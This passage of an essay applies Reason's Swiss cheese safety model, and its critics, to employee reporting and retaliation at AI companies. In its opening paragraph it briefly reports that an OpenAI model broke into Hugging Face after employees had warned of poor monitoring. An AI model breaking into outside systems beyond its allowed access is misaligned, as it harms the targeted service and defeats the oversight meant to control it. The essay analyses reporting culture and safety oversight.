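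Hopkins seems right about this. According to House Democrats, two OpenAI employees warned executives about poor monitoring months before the company's model broke into Hugging Face. An investigator applying his distinction could ask who received those warnings, what each person did, and whether a different response at any point would have prevented the break-in.

Hopkins concedes more on independence. He admits in a footnote that barriers are often not fully independent and that the collapse of one sometimes brings down the rest, but says this "is not the fault of the model". That is fair to Reason, who wrote about culture himself, but less fair to people who have seen only a picture of separate slices. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, tested health professionals on the diagram. Only half understood that the arrow through the holes stands for the path towards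 an accident, as Larouzee and Le Coze report, and only 30% recognised an active error as one of the holes. Readers who misunderstand the arrow are unlikely to work out that one cause can open several holes.

Sidney Dekker, another critic, warns that people who see an organisation as a set of independent parts may improve each part and neglect the whole. A company could make this mistake if it treated AIWI's aim of making protections strong at every level as a checklist. It might buy better reporting software, appoint a new investigator and write a clearer policy while its staff remained just as afraid.

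Critics also call the model static. Safeguard's *pure reason* objects that it can't capture the gradual erosion of safety, although Reason once drew a mouse nibbling at one of the layers. Larouzee and Le Coze answer that the model covers the whole system, because it includes senior managers' decisions as well as front-line mistakes. That is true, and Reason's holes do move, but moving holes represent a safeguard that fails intermittently better than one that gets a little worse every year.

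Erosion is a particular problem for employee reporting. A company might skip one minor test because the results would arrive late. If nothing bad happens, it might skip two tests before the next release and four before the one after. No single decision seems serious enough to report, and new employees assume the shorter list of tests is normal.

Another complaint is that the model is too general to help anyone find the holes in a real organisation. Reason replied that he had never intended it as a strictly scientific model, and that practical usefulness mattered more. Provan and Rae, two safety scientists who discussed the model on their podcast, call this "the worst excuse possible" for an academic to give. The complaint is justified for reporting systems, because drawing a slice labelled "internal channel" doesn't show whether the investigator can contact the board without an executive's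 permission. Detailed criteria, such as the 29 that the Future of Life Institute uses to rate policies, are much better for finding such holes.

Larouzee and Le Coze suggest that critics had commercial as well as scientific reasons to attack a successful model, since many safety researchers sell advice. Reason also sold advice, through a consulting company with Wreathall. These commercial interests could help explain why the argument became so heated, but they don't settle who is right.

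### Holes that someone makes on purpose

Deliberate retaliation fits the model worst. Perneger observes that the model directs attention to randomness rather than deliberate action. That focus suits hospital errors such as a tired nurse misreading a label. Reason wanted organisations to stop blaming individuals for such errors, and cited a finding that about 90% of quality lapses in aircraft maintenance were blameless.

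A manager who buries a report acts deliberately, and he can line up the holes himself. In a single week he could close the evaluator's complaint, tell the board that she is difficult to work with, and remind her of her confidentiality agreement before she speaks to a regulator. In the calculation, his interference would be another common cause, and a clever manager would target whichever layer she planned to use next.

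Better procedures make this harder, for example by sending complaints about him to someone he can't influence. But the company also has to discipline him, or his colleagues will learn that retaliation goes unpunished. Reason's approach allows for discipline. He argued that people will report problems only in a "just culture", where everyone understands the line between blameless and blameworthy acts. An honest report should be treated as blameless even if it turns out to be wrong, and punishing someone for making it should be treated as blameworthy. The line is less clear for an employee who shares information with an outside researcher, as the dispute over OpenAI's dismissals showed.

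### Using reports to find the holes

Reason saw employees' reports as more than another slice in the model. He wrote that effective risk management "depends crucially on establishing a reporting culture", because an organisation can't discover its recurring weaknesses without detailed accounts of accidents and near misses. He thought the complete absence of such a culture in the Soviet Union contributed crucially to the Chernobyl disaster.

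On this view, a report about a skipped test lets the company run the test before the release and find out why one director was able to cancel it. Finding out why is useful even if the report arrives too late or the test later shows that the model was harmless. Reporting also offers some defence against erosion, because someone who reads a year's reports together may notice that the list of tests is getting shorter, even if no single report shows it.

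A company can also look for latent conditions before anyone needs the channel. Reason admired "high reliability organisations", such as air traffic control centres, which have fewer accidents than their dangerous work would suggest. They continually rehearse familiar failures and try to imagine new ones. An AI company could rehearse by sending an invented version of report B through its portal and checking who receives it, whether that person understands the test, and whether an answer arrives before the planned launch. This would quickly show whether the portal forwards complaints to the director they are about. It would not show how many employees are too frightened to use the portal, because the person who sends a practice report risks nothing.
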